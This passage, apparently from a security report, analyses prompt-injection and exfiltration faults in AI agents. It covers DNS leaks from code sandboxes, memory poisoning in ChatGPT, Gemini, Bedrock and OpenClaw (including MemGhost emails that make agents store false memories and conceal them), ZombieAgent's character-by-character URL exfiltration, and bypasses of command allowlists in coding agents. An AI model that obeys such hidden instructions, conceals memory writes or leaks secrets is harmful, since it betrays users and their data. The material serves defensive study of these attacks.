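The researchers built the remote shell because AWS's security team had asked for a full demonstration of two-way communication. They finished it in late October. In the demonstration, instructions hidden in a spreadsheet file led the agent to write and run code that contacted the researchers' server. Through this channel, the researchers listed the files in a test account on S3, AWS's storage service, and copied out invented customer records and keys.

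How much an attacker could have taken from a customer depended on the interpreter's permissions. A default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 store and every stored secret in the account. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that customers give sandboxed interpreters more powerful permissions than they would give one with internet access, because they trust the sandbox. The team gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. If it is true, that trust made the leak more dangerous.

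AWS said publicly that its services were operating as expected. It said that sandbox mode gave access only to S3 and allowed DNS lookups so that S3 would work. It recommended VPC mode for customers who wanted complete isolation, and thanked McQuade for a report that had led it to clarify its documentation.

The reason is valid, but it justifies only part of what AWS had allowed. A program has to look up S3's address before it can use S3, but it doesn't have to look up names under a stranger's domain. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026), by a cloud consultant who maintains a security-scanning tool, describes testing all three modes on 26 April. In sandbox mode, AWS's own names still resolved and S3 was still reachable, but lookups for two well-known outside sites failed. AWS had evidently found a way to keep S3 working without leaving lookups open to all domains.

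Closing the channel may have been harder than it sounds. AWS said only that it withdrew the November fix "due to other factors", which could mean that the fix broke customers' software. If so, AWS was choosing in December between a known leak and an unreliable service, and expected a good repair to take a lot of work. Without AWS's own account, we can't tell whether it saw the decision that way. Publication probably changed its mind, since it closed the channel within a month afterward, having declined to do so for most of the winter.

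The change to the documentation did little for customers who had already chosen sandbox mode, because they would have had to reread the page to learn that its isolation was incomplete. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reported that the issue had no CVE identifier at the time. Security teams use these reference numbers to track known faults, so a company that depended on them would have missed the issue.

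Gebala dates the product's preview to 16 July 2025 and its general availability to 13 October. By the October date, AWS had known for more than five weeks that DNS lookups left the sandbox, although it had not yet seen the remote shell.

#### A second team

Unit 42 reported the same channel to AWS on 17 November 2025, eleven weeks after the first report. Its researchers found it in a different way, by examining the settings that AWS supplies to each sandbox, which included an S3 address for uploading logs. They reasoned that the sandbox must be able to look up S3's name to use that address, so they tested what else it could look up. They tried an AWS name, then google.com, and finally a name under their own domain with a made-up secret in it. All three lookups worked, and the secret appeared in their server's log.

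The team probably found this independently. It reported the problem four months before BeyondTrust published anything, followed a different clue, and mentions no earlier discovery in its account. But neither company addresses the question, and researchers in this field do talk to one another. AWS had reports from two outside teams when it decided in December to leave the channel open. Since two teams had found it within eleven weeks, an attacker might find it too.

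#### What stayed open

VPC mode, which AWS recommended for complete isolation, could leak in the same way. Gebala set it up with no route to the internet. The interpreter could not connect to outside servers, but it could still look up google.com, because a private AWS network by default uses an AWS resolver that will look up any name. When he added a DNS firewall that allowed only AWS names, outside lookups failed too. AWS recommends that firewall, but customers have to know to add it. Gebala showed that lookups were possible, but he did not run a server to receive them, so he did not demonstrate a completed theft.

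He also thought that AWS had tightened sandbox mode before Unit 42 published its findings on 7 April, and suggested that the team might have been describing public mode instead. A simpler explanation is that the sandbox was still open when Unit 42 published and had been closed by the time Gebala tested it, since BeyondTrust dates the repair to 15 April.

AWS offers customers an automatic check of the network mode, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which fails an interpreter in public or sandbox mode and passes one in VPC mode. Requiring a private network is reasonable, but the check now gives the wrong result for DNS leaks because it fails sandbox mode, which blocks outside lookups, and passes VPC mode, which may allow them.

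S3 is another possible exit from sandbox mode. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* argues that the mode is not enough to protect the interpreter's credentials, because the mode still allows access to S3. Gebala describes a related risk, which he did not test. If the interpreter's permissions allowed it to write to an attacker's storage, code inside could upload the data there. AWS's current documentation page, *Resource management*, is more accurate than the original wording, since it describes "limited external network access to AWS services" and mentions S3.

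One unguarded DNS channel is weak evidence against perimeter controls in general. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* that such controls are "architecturally insufficient" for environments where agents run code, but a month later AWS closed this channel by tightening one. The S3 route does show that there may be several exits to guard.

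### A repair that did not last

Anthropic acted faster than AWS, at least the first time. Zenity Labs reported the leak from the hosted Claude sandbox on 28 November 2025. Anthropic confirmed it on 4 December and paid a bounty on 8 December. The researcher tested again on 12 December and found the channel closed.

Several months later, while writing up the work, the researcher repeated the test out of curiosity, using the same setup. The lookups arrived again because a newer deployment had reopened the channel.

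This time the researcher went further and built a remote shell. The attack used a type of Python file that can run code when a program opens it. When asked to look at such a file, Claude opened it without checking its contents, and the hidden code began requesting instructions from the researcher's server. The only sign of trouble for a user would have been that Claude could not answer until the session ended.

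The researcher reported this on 29 May 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate the same day. Another researcher had already told the company that lookups were getting out again, and it was tracking the problem. Anthropic reasoned that the shell and the original leak used the same path, so one fix would stop both. This is technically sound, because a reply can't come back if the lookup never leaves. Zenity Labs gives no date for a second fix.

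The channel was therefore open again for some of the 168 days between the two tests. The published dates don't show when it reopened, when the other researcher noticed, or whether Anthropic's staff would have found it without help.

A regression test should have caught this one, because the original attack worked again unchanged, unlike the ones Elad Meged reported. A test that repeated the attack after each deployment and checked an outside server would have failed on the first day. Anthropic may have had such a test but run it outside the live environment, where the network settings may differ. The test may also have checked only for the 403 error, which never went away.

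### Sorting the four products

The record clearly shows two of the four possible histories behind a shipped fault here: acceptance at AWS and a regression at Anthropic. It contains much less evidence of how each fault first arose.

| Case | Most likely history | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, to June 2025 | Wrong test: someone judged the commands safe | Whether anyone considered data leaving through them |
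| AgentCore, to September 2025 | Never looked for, or wrong test | Whether AWS knew that outside names would resolve |
| AgentCore, December 2025 to April 2026 | Accepted | Why AWS withdrew its first fix |
| ChatGPT, to February 2026 | Cannot be determined | When OpenAI found the fault, and what it then decided |
| Claude's hosted sandbox, to December 2025 | Never looked for, or wrong test | Which of the two |
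| Claude's hosted sandbox, by May 2026 | Regressed | Whether a regression test existed |

Somebody at AWS must have known that DNS lookups worked in AgentCore, since they were deliberately enabled for S3. Yet the documentation promised complete isolation. Most likely, the people who enabled lookups saw them as part of making storage work, and nobody listed them as a way for data to leave. That would put the original fault under "never looked for". But if AWS tested the sandbox by requesting an outside page, it did look, and the test gave a misleading result.

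Anthropic fixed a DNS leak in Claude Code in June 2025, less than six months before Zenity's first report about Anthropic's hosted sandbox, so the company already knew the technique. The people responsible for the sandbox, which used a network filter instead of Claude Code's approval prompts, may not have learned about the earlier leak. Or they may have tested for DNS leaks and misread the result. A shared list of known leaks would help in the first case, and a better rule for deciding whether a test has passed would help in the second.

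The ChatGPT case is the hardest to classify. According to Check Point Research, OpenAI confirmed that it had already identified the underlying problem internally, and it completed the fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point is the only public source for this statement, which is given without a date for either the internal discovery or the outside report. If OpenAI found the fault a few days before Check Point reported it, its own testing caught the problem, but late. If it had known for months, it had accepted the risk for that time, or at least given the repair a low priority. If it knew before release, the case belongs with AWS's December decision. Knowing when OpenAI first recorded the problem and when DNS lookups first became possible from the environment would narrow this down considerably.

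## Case reports: untrusted content written into memory

The DNS attacks normally ended with the session, but an attacker who also gets a sentence into the agent's memory can influence later sessions, perhaps long after the user has deleted the email that contained it.

Suppose the inbox agent reads an email on Monday that falsely claims the user's daily sending limit on Zelle, a US payment service, has risen to $10,000. The email also contains hidden instructions to remember the new limit and not mention it. The agent saves the limit as a fact about the user and returns an ordinary summary of the inbox. Two weeks later, the user opens a new conversation and asks whether a payment of $8,000 will go through. The harness loads the saved facts before the model runs, and the model answers yes. Nothing in its input shows that a stranger supplied the figure. *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent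 False Memories in AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the false limit as a test case from an experiment on agents that read email.

Each of the agent's steps was normal, since users want it to read mail, save facts and use them later. The fault is that saving a stranger's claim turned it into a trusted fact.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which untrusted content can be written into an agent's memory, and nine structural weaknesses that make those channels exploitable. Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, which seems to summarise the same study, lists the channels as explicit writes, policy-driven writes (the agent saves information according to standing rules), compaction (it condenses a long conversation) and the synthesis of procedures from experience (it turns finished tasks into instructions for similar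 ones). Writes that bypass the model, such as those made through a forged web request, don't clearly fit any of the four.

### ChatGPT's save tool

ChatGPT saves a memory by calling a tool. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind the blog Embrace The Red, showed that a web page or document could make ChatGPT call this tool. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to read the page.

OpenAI introduced the memory feature in February 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). Rehberger reported the problem in May, and OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue, not a security issue.

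In June Rehberger sent a more damaging version, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time the page planted an instruction instead of a false fact. ChatGPT was to include an invisible image from his server in its replies, with the user's data in the image's address. ChatGPT loaded the instruction into every new conversation, so the server kept receiving what the user typed and what ChatGPT answered.

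Rehberger had already reported the leak through images in April 2023. That December, OpenAI added a check on whether an address was safe to display, but the check ran on the user's device and only in the web version. Rehberger warned that other apps remained exposed, and in 2024 the new macOS and Android apps came out with the same vulnerability. Running the old attack against each new app would have caught it, although this was not quite a regression, because those apps had never had the fix.

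OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024. The fix blocked the image route, but Rehberger noted that a web page could still write anything to ChatGPT's memory. This may be partly because security staff test for security faults, and OpenAI's first response had been that a false memory on its own wasn't one.

### A write that waits for the user's reply

Google's Gemini was better defended because it generally does not call sensitive tools while processing untrusted content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got around this by delaying the write to memory.

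The user uploads a document and asks Gemini for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini end its summary with an instruction to save certain details if the user gives a particular short answer, and a question that invites that answer. When the user answers "yes", Gemini saves the details as if the user had asked it to. In the demonstration, Gemini recorded that Rehberger was 102 years old and repeated this when he asked his age.

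Google's safeguard depended on what Gemini was processing when it called the tool. Gemini made the call while processing a one-word reply from the user, with the document's instruction still in the context. A tester who uploaded the document and stopped after reading the summary would have found the memory unchanged.

Rehberger reported the memory attack in December 2024, more than a year after reporting the delaying technique it uses. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low. That rating has some merit, because the victim has to upload a hostile document and then keep talking to Gemini, which displays a notice whenever its memory changes. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual user could still be significant.

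After the earlier report, Google restricted the links that Gemini could display, according to Techzine. This removed the known way to get data out, but Google did nothing further about the delayed calls. As with OpenAI's fix, untrusted content could still be written into memory. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (Schneier, 2025) describes later research that demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini assistants through ordinary material such as emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Permanent memory poisoning was one of the five classes of attack.

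### Summaries written after the session closes

Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service for building agents, can remember past sessions. When a session closes or times out, a model summarises the conversation using a template, and the summary becomes part of the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep summaries for up to 365 days, so an instruction planted in a summary could persist through 52 weekly sessions.

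Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes an attack on a travel assistant that the team had built on this service. The template asked for the user's goals and the assistant's actions, but the model also received everything the assistant's tools had returned, including the full text of any web page. The team's hostile page imitated the markers that separate the conversation from the instructions to the summariser. The model mistook part of the page for its own instructions and copied the attacker's orders into the summary. In later sessions, the assistant sent the user's conversation history to an outside server, using its ordinary tool for reading web pages.

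The original conversation looked normal because the hidden text was aimed at the summariser and was unrelated to the user's question. Even a tester who inspected the agent's memory just before closing the session would have found nothing, because nothing had been written to it yet.

Amazon responded that developers can easily mitigate the problem by turning on Guardrails, its optional filter, with the policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 had run its demonstration with Guardrails off, so it didn't test Amazon's claim. Unit 42 agreed that the platform itself had no vulnerability, and recommended both Guardrails and a competing filter from its own parent company.

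### Files that load at the start of every session

Other agents keep their memory in plain text files. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has one file for standing instructions and another for what it has learned about the user. Its harness loads the core files at the start of each session. Coding agents' project files work the same way. An agent that can edit ordinary files can often edit these too, so a vendor can't protect them just by restricting a save-memory tool.

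A false note in a file that loads every time can affect every session, whereas one in a dated log may lie unused until the agent looks it up. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a program to write attack emails, and by default they gave it only a fifth as much credit for a write to the retrieved kind of storage as for a write to the kind that always loads. They tested the emails on OpenClaw and on an agent built with the developer kit for Claude Code. Project files can also arrive already poisoned, since anyone who can change a shared repository can change the instructions in it.

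One agent may also be able to write to another's memory. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore could read every stored secret in an account. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, a security vendor's account of Unit 42's finding, explains that any agent with this role could also read and poison every other agent's memory. AWS replied that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system". That is sensible advice, but it would only help developers who read it before taking the quickest route to a working agent.

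### Forged requests and pre-filled links

A web page can sometimes write to memory without the model reading anything. When someone is logged in to a service, the browser may attach proof of the login to any request it sends there, even one triggered by another site's page. If the service doesn't check where the request came from, it treats it as the user's own. This old web attack is called cross-site request forgery. The security company LayerX described its use against ChatGPT's memory in connection with OpenAI's Atlas browser.

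A prompt filter could not stop such a write because no prompt is involved. The standard web defence is to require that the request include a secret value that only the service's own pages contain. A conventional penetration test would look for that value, but a red team that only tried prompts would miss the problem.

Some assistants accept pre-filled links, which open a new conversation with a request already typed in. A company can put such a link behind a button on its site, with a request to remember the company as a source worth recommending. When the user clicks the button, the model receives the request as if the user had written it, so a safeguard that treats outside content as untrusted may not apply.

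Companies already try to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memory. Microsoft reported on the practice in February 2026, and Automation Switch gives Microsoft's count as 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies in 14 industries over 60 days. The figure doesn't show how many assistants stored the recommendations or acted on them. A planted recommendation doesn't need to send data out, so fixes that only block data from leaving would not stop it.

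### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, in September 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains how it worked. The attacker sent an email with instructions in white text on a white background, or in tiny letters. When the agent read the inbox, it followed the instructions, added private data to the end of a web address and opened it. The request came from OpenAI's own servers, so the victim's employer could not have seen it on the company network.

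OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open addresses only in the exact form it had received them. ChatGPT could no longer add anything to an address, so it seemed unable to put data in one.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company's researcher Zvika Babo got past the rule. The attacker supplies a complete address for each letter and digit, and one for the space. ChatGPT sends a name by opening the address for each letter in turn, and the attacker's server records the sequence. Because the requests might arrive out of order, Babo made a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. Ten positions need 360 addresses for letters and digits.

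OpenAI's rule prevented ChatGPT from writing data into an address, but ChatGPT could still send data through its choice of address. If an agent can choose among n addresses, each request can carry log₂ n bits. With 37 addresses, this is about 5.2 bits, enough for one character. With only two, each request would carry one bit, which is slow but sufficient to send a password. A vendor testing the rule as written, by asking ChatGPT to alter an address, would have missed this because the rule would have worked every time.

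#### The memory step

The basic attack leaked data once. To make the attack permanent, Babo needed to use ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI had restricted in two ways. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat where it had used a connector, the feature that links it to services such as Gmail. It also could not open an attacker's address that it had found in memory.

Babo found that ChatGPT could still work in the opposite order, reading its memory and then using a connector. It would also follow instructions in a file the user had shared to change its memory. He used such a file to plant two rules in memory. Whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT was to find an email from the attacker by its subject line and follow the instructions in it. Whenever the user shared something sensitive, ChatGPT was to save it to memory. The addresses stayed in the email, so the limit on opening addresses from memory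 did not apply. Presumably the attacker could also change the instructions by sending another email with the same subject.

A tester could have checked both of OpenAI's limits and found that they worked as intended, because the attack depended on the order of the steps.

Radware also described how a planted file could do harm without leaking data, by altering the medical history in ChatGPT's memory and so leading it to give dangerous advice. In another version of the attack, ChatGPT sent addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which emailed the same instructions to each address.

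Babo reported the attack through the bounty platform Bugcrowd on 26 September 2025, and Bugcrowd reproduced it within four days. Radware had to ask about progress in late October. OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Radware claims a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack but does not say how many attempts it made. The company sells protection for agents and advertised a trial of it in the same article.

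It is less clear how OpenAI fixed the problem. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that Radware gave no details of the fix. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that OpenAI restricted the opening of links from emails, with exceptions. If that was the whole fix, OpenAI again limited how data could leave ChatGPT but not what could be written into its memory. Repeated bypasses of this kind also occur in coding agents.

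### One email and no second chance

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is the best measure of how well memory poisoning can work. Their attacker is an outsider who can send the victim one email and never sees the result. The attacker knows that an agent reads the inbox, but not which model it uses, what it has stored or what the user will ask. But they can practise beforehand on an imitation of the agent.

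The researchers used such an imitation to train MemGhost, the program that writes the emails. MemGhost earned a reward when the imitation agent stored the false memory and did not reveal this in its reply. For testing, the researchers put each attack email among harmless ones on a working mail server. They counted an attack as a full success only if the agent stored the memory, gave no sign of it to the user and then behaved differently in a new session.

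They ran 56 cases kept out of training. The agent checked the mail on a schedule in background mode and at the user's request in foreground mode.

| Model and mode | Memory stored | Reply gave no sign | Later behaviour changed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, background | 54 | 56 | 49 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4, foreground | 53 | 46 | 49 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, background | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
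| Claude Sonnet 4.6, foreground | 29 | 29 | 27 | 27 |

The researchers also tried five standard hand-written attacks, which contained more or less open instructions to the agent to save something and not mention it. None of the five got either model to store a memory in any case or mode, across 560 runs per model. A vendor that tested with only these attacks would have concluded that its agent was safe.

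The success rates may be upper estimates. The researchers started with 200 false memories, inserted each directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour, so the results cover only false memories already known to work once stored. The test also began with the email already in the inbox, past any spam filter. Yechao Zhang, the first author, later told The Hacker News that the team had sent the emails through ordinary Gmail accounts and that the agent still wrote to memory in more than half the cases. The team has not yet published that test in full.

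OpenClaw's developers objected that the setup ignored their guidance, which is to have a separate agent with no memory or file tools read untrusted email and pass a summary to the main agent. The criticism is fair, and this arrangement would probably stop many attacks. But a false claim could survive in the summary, as the planted orders did in Unit 42's travel assistant. The developers also cited a public challenge in which thousands of emails failed to make an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret. That challenge tested data theft, so its result is weak evidence about attacks on memory.

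### Why ordinary tests pass

A standard test of an agent starts with an empty memory, ends when the session ends, and scores the agent's reply. The results are repeatable because nothing carries over from one case to the next, but each of these three features hides part of a memory attack.

In the GPT-5.4 background runs, whether a tester would have detected the attack depended on what they checked. None of the 56 replies showed any sign of it, so a test that scored replies would have passed the agent every time. Comparing the memory files before and after would have revealed 54 writes. Asking a question in a new session would have exposed 49 changes in behaviour, but only if the question related to the false memory.

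A test that starts with an empty memory never examines an agent that already holds a hostile instruction, so it can't reveal that reading memory and then using a connector gets around a safeguard. Resetting the memory after each case also deletes any evidence stored there.

Zhang and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks each cover only half of the attack. Some, including AgentDojo, test whether an injection hijacks the current task. Others start with a memory store the testers have already corrupted and measure what the agent does. A product might do reasonably well on both even if nobody had tested whether an email could get into the store without a tester putting it there.

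*AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, in Homeland Security News Wire, describes a study by Hadis Karimipour and a colleague at the University of Calgary of what happens after a false entry is in an agent's memory. They examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks. Attacks that waited for a trigger or slowly shifted the agent's behaviour could pass checks of individual steps until the effects appeared in later interactions. The simulations started with the false entry already stored, so the study supports the case for longer tests but doesn't show how often a real attacker would get that far.

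A vendor's definition of a vulnerability can also keep these faults out of its tests. OpenClaw's security policy excludes prompt injection unless it also bypasses a boundary such as the sandbox or an approval rule. MemGhost bypasses none, because the agent writes the memory with tools it has permission to use. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report in May 2024 based on a similar distinction. The distinction is reasonable for a single bad answer but works poorly for memory, because the permitted write itself gives a stranger's text lasting influence over the agent.

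### What the defences leave open

Rehberger recommends that agents ask for confirmation before saving a memory. This would reveal most of the writes described here to the user, if the confirmation prompt showed the exact text and its source. Users might still approve a malicious write, since a false payment limit looks like any other fact. Users of Claude Code approved most of the prompts they saw. An agent working in the background would have to hold the write until the user returned.

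Visible memory gives users a chance to find and delete false entries. Gemini notifies users of each change, and ChatGPT users can review what it has stored. Both safeguards depend on the user checking, usually after the entry has been saved. Some agents keep memories in databases that people can't easily read.

When Zhang and colleagues added a line to the user's message asking the agent what it had done, fully successful attacks against GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw fell from 42 of 56 to 1. But the agent still stored the false memory in 38 cases, and the user would then have had to remove it. Even with this request, 13 attacks fully succeeded against Sonnet 4.6.

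Separating memory from connected apps is stronger in principle because it doesn't rely on the user noticing anything, but it has to cover every order of events and every source of untrusted text. OpenAI's version didn't cover the case where ChatGPT read its memory before using a connector, and OpenAI didn't treat a shared file as a risk to memory.

Automatic detectors missed many MemGhost attacks. One that inspects incoming text missed about 92% of the emails. Another, which reviews the agent's whole sequence of actions, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw but 40% of those on the Claude Code agent. A model whose developers had trained it to ignore instructions in outside content still stored the false memory about half the time.

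OpenClaw's developers are considering labeling each memory with its source and logging every write. A harness could then avoid treating a sentence from an email as the user's own preference. Summaries that mix the user's words with a stranger's are harder to handle. The harness would have to either label the whole summary as untrusted, which would make it much less useful, or have some way to trace each sentence to its source.

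## Penetration tests: faults where components meet

Researchers who report a single leak rarely learn what the developers expected to stop it. Penetration testers are more likely to find out, because the product's owner has authorised the attack and may show them the code. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested two proprietary agent products and then asked the development teams what protection they had built in.

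### A bug-fixing assistant

The first product repairs code stored on GitHub. It starts from an issue, a bug report that anyone with access to the project can write. When the project's owner adds a special tag to an issue, the product copies the code to a server, where one or more agents look for the cause. A majority vote or another model then picks the best diagnosis. If the owner has turned on editing, more agents write repairs, and a model selects one for the owner to review.

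The weaker attacker in the test could only read the code and write issues. This attacker needed the owner to add the tag, but an owner who wanted the bug fixed would do that anyway. The stronger attacker could also change the project's code, so they could leave a malicious program there for the assistant to run.

The assistant compared each issue with the code and often relied on the issue when the two disagreed, so an invented error message could get it to alter its own copy of the code. The owner might see nothing wrong, because GitHub displays the issue formatted while the assistant reads the raw text. The testers hid instructions in a link with no visible label, which appeared on the page as blank space.

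An attacker could also refine an attack on their own project before using it on another, because the assistant was open to the public and posted detailed comments even when an attack failed.

The testers took over the server by using the assistant's ability to run commands. The developers had restricted it to a list of commands that agents often used in benchmark runs, leaving out any they considered dangerous. Benchmark runs show which commands an agent needs, but because they include no attacker, they don't reveal what else those commands could do. Two common utilities on the list have little-known features that start other programs. The developers had banned one of these features but overlooked another in the same utility.

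The testers could now run any program, and they opened a remote shell from the assistant's container to an outside server. The container also had access to cloud storage that held copies of other projects that used the assistant. An issue filed on one project could therefore expose the code of others.

### A platform for building agents

The second product let users assemble chatbots from ready-made tools. The testers treated the attacker as an ordinary user of the platform and examined whether that user could get further into the company's servers than the company intended. They did not consider users who deliberately build malicious chatbots, since that is not a fault in the platform.

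Two of the tools ran Python code. When the testers asked an agent to write code that would open a remote shell, the model output a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The other tool's debugging page ran any code the user supplied, with no model needed. Inside the container, besides the open network and leftover files described earlier, the testers found security certificates and the addresses of internal services, which could help an attacker get further into the system.

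The platform had few restrictions because its developers thought of it as a playground and expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent into production. But users could publish an agent from the playground directly to a public web address without adding those safeguards.

### What the developers had relied on

The bug-fixing assistant's team had treated an owner who tags an issue as "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". That might be fair if owners could see everything the agent would read, but the hidden link shows that they can't.

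The team had also relied on lists of permitted and forbidden commands. A command that matched the permitted list skipped the check against the forbidden list, so an attacker could get a forbidden command past the check by attaching it to a permitted one.

The last protection, the monitoring in the company's existing cloud infrastructure, did not flag the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service, not from an outside address. Trusting internal services is a sensible way to reduce false alarms with ordinary applications, which only do what their programmers wrote, but an agent can also follow instructions in a stranger's bug report.

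These answers explain the faults better than the case reports do. The developers had thought about security, but each protection came from a setting where no attacker could choose the agent's next command. More of the same testing would probably not have helped much.

The study covers only two unnamed products and one team of testers, and gives no success rates. The first product ran on open-source models from 2025, so newer models might resist some of the injections. To see whether security had improved, Eykholt and colleagues examined the February 2026 code of OpenClaw. It had many more defences, including containers for tools and detailed permission lists. But the main session still ran outside a sandbox by default, and the permission rules were so complicated that users could easily weaken them by mistake. One open-source project can't show whether proprietary products have improved.

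### Two flaws that seemed useless

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The product can act on websites where the user has logged in. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system fitted together, but the flaws the team found were in the version OpenAI had already released to the public.

The team found two conventional software vulnerabilities. At first it thought other parts of the product's design prevented attackers from exploiting them. It then combined them with agent hijacking in an attack that got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

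OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report but doesn't say what it changed. It probably fixed the conventional flaws, since nobody has a complete fix for hijacking. OpenAI also doesn't say how many attempts the 50% figure is based on or what conditions the attack required.

Sources disagree about who first dismissed the flaws. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the mistake to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's post attributes it to CAISI. CAISI's own statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), refers readers to the companies' posts for details. In either account, an expert judged two real flaws harmless. A vendor's security staff could easily make the same mistake and give the repair the lowest priority.

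The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025, before either product was released, and continued through both releases. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and access to its monitoring models' private reasoning. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

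The institute's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Most of the work concerned jailbreaking, but some of the faults were in the product's configuration and let harmful content enter or leave without passing through moderation. The institute found these faults by testing the product end to end, and a test of the moderation system alone would have missed them.

### Three rounds with Claude Code Action

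GitHub can start a workflow automatically whenever someone files an issue or proposes a change. Coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can run in these workflows, sorting bug reports or reviewing code without anyone approving each step. A workflow often has access to secrets, such as a token that lets it change the project's code. A stranger who files an issue may therefore be writing to an agent whose workflow can access such secrets.

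Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked the three vendors' own projects, using configurations the vendors shipped or recommended. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged disclosed the findings in late July 2026 and showed the full attacks in August at Black Hat, a security conference. An attendee's notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, give the fullest account of the attack on Anthropic's project. Anthropic's Claude Code Action starts work when someone mentions Claude in an issue.

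Because nobody is there to approve commands, Anthropic had approved some in advance, including a few for saving and publishing code changes. It ran 23 checks for signs that a command had another one hidden inside it. Meged read the manual for one of the approved commands and found an option for specifying a program to run. A command using that option passed the checks because it had none of the punctuation they searched for. An attacker could put this command in an issue and steal every secret in the workflow.

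Anthropic removed most of the commands. Meged then found that Claude Code automatically approved a list of more than 40 others because they only read files. A second, shorter list restricted file-reading commands to the project's folder, but it omitted at least five of the commands on the first list. The agent could use one of these to read any file on the machine. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model, the set of attacks it was trying to prevent, but that it would be interested if data could get out.

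Meged used the command to read the workflow's secrets. An optional reporting feature then copied the result of every tool call into a summary page, where he could collect the secrets. Anthropic stopped secrets from leaking through the summary page but did not change the file reading.

For the third round, Meged needed another way to get data out. Claude Code could fetch pages from about 98 websites without asking for permission, so that it could read documentation. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and see its download count. Meged published 64 entries, one for each character that might appear in a secret, and had the agent fetch the entries for the secret's characters in order. The public download counts then revealed the secret. ZombieAgent had used the same principle to take data out of ChatGPT.

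OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, rates this last fault 6.0 out of 10. Every version from 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163 had it, so the first two patches did not create the third route. Those patches closed easier routes, and Meged then looked for what remained. He says each patch also showed him where to look next.

The patches made theft slower. The first attack took everything with a single command, while the third needed a separate fetch for each character, so a 40-character token would take 40 fetches. But the third attack was also harder to notice, because the agent never contacted a server belonging to the attacker. The three rounds took about three months.

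Other teams found faults in the same product. Microsoft (2026) reported that Claude Code Action removed secrets from the environment of shell commands but did not give its file-reading tool the same protection. GMO Flatt Security examined the action's broad default permissions. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that Anthropic's example workflow let anyone trigger the agent. Anthropic's documentation warned that this setting was risky, but many projects copied the example. In February 2026, attackers used a similar weakness in the workflow of Cline, another coding agent, to steal a token for publishing Cline and release an unauthorised version.

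### Google's top score and OpenAI's shared folder

Google's Gemini CLI had a more serious fault, at least by its score. Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), dates from 24 April 2026 and has a severity of 10.0, the maximum. It credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. (The score isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6.0, which uses a newer version of the scale and covers only one channel for stealing data.)

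The advisory describes two faults. First, when Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it, so a stranger's proposed change could include malicious settings. Second, in the mode that approves every tool call, it ignored detailed limits on commands, so an operator who meant to permit one harmless command could in fact permit all of them. Google had recommended a strict list of permitted commands for workflows in which strangers' issues reach the agent.

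Google had also tried to keep secrets from the agent by running it in a process without them. But the parent process still had them, and according to the notes on Meged's talk, the agent could read the settings held in the parent's memory. One issue could let an outsider change Gemini CLI's own code.

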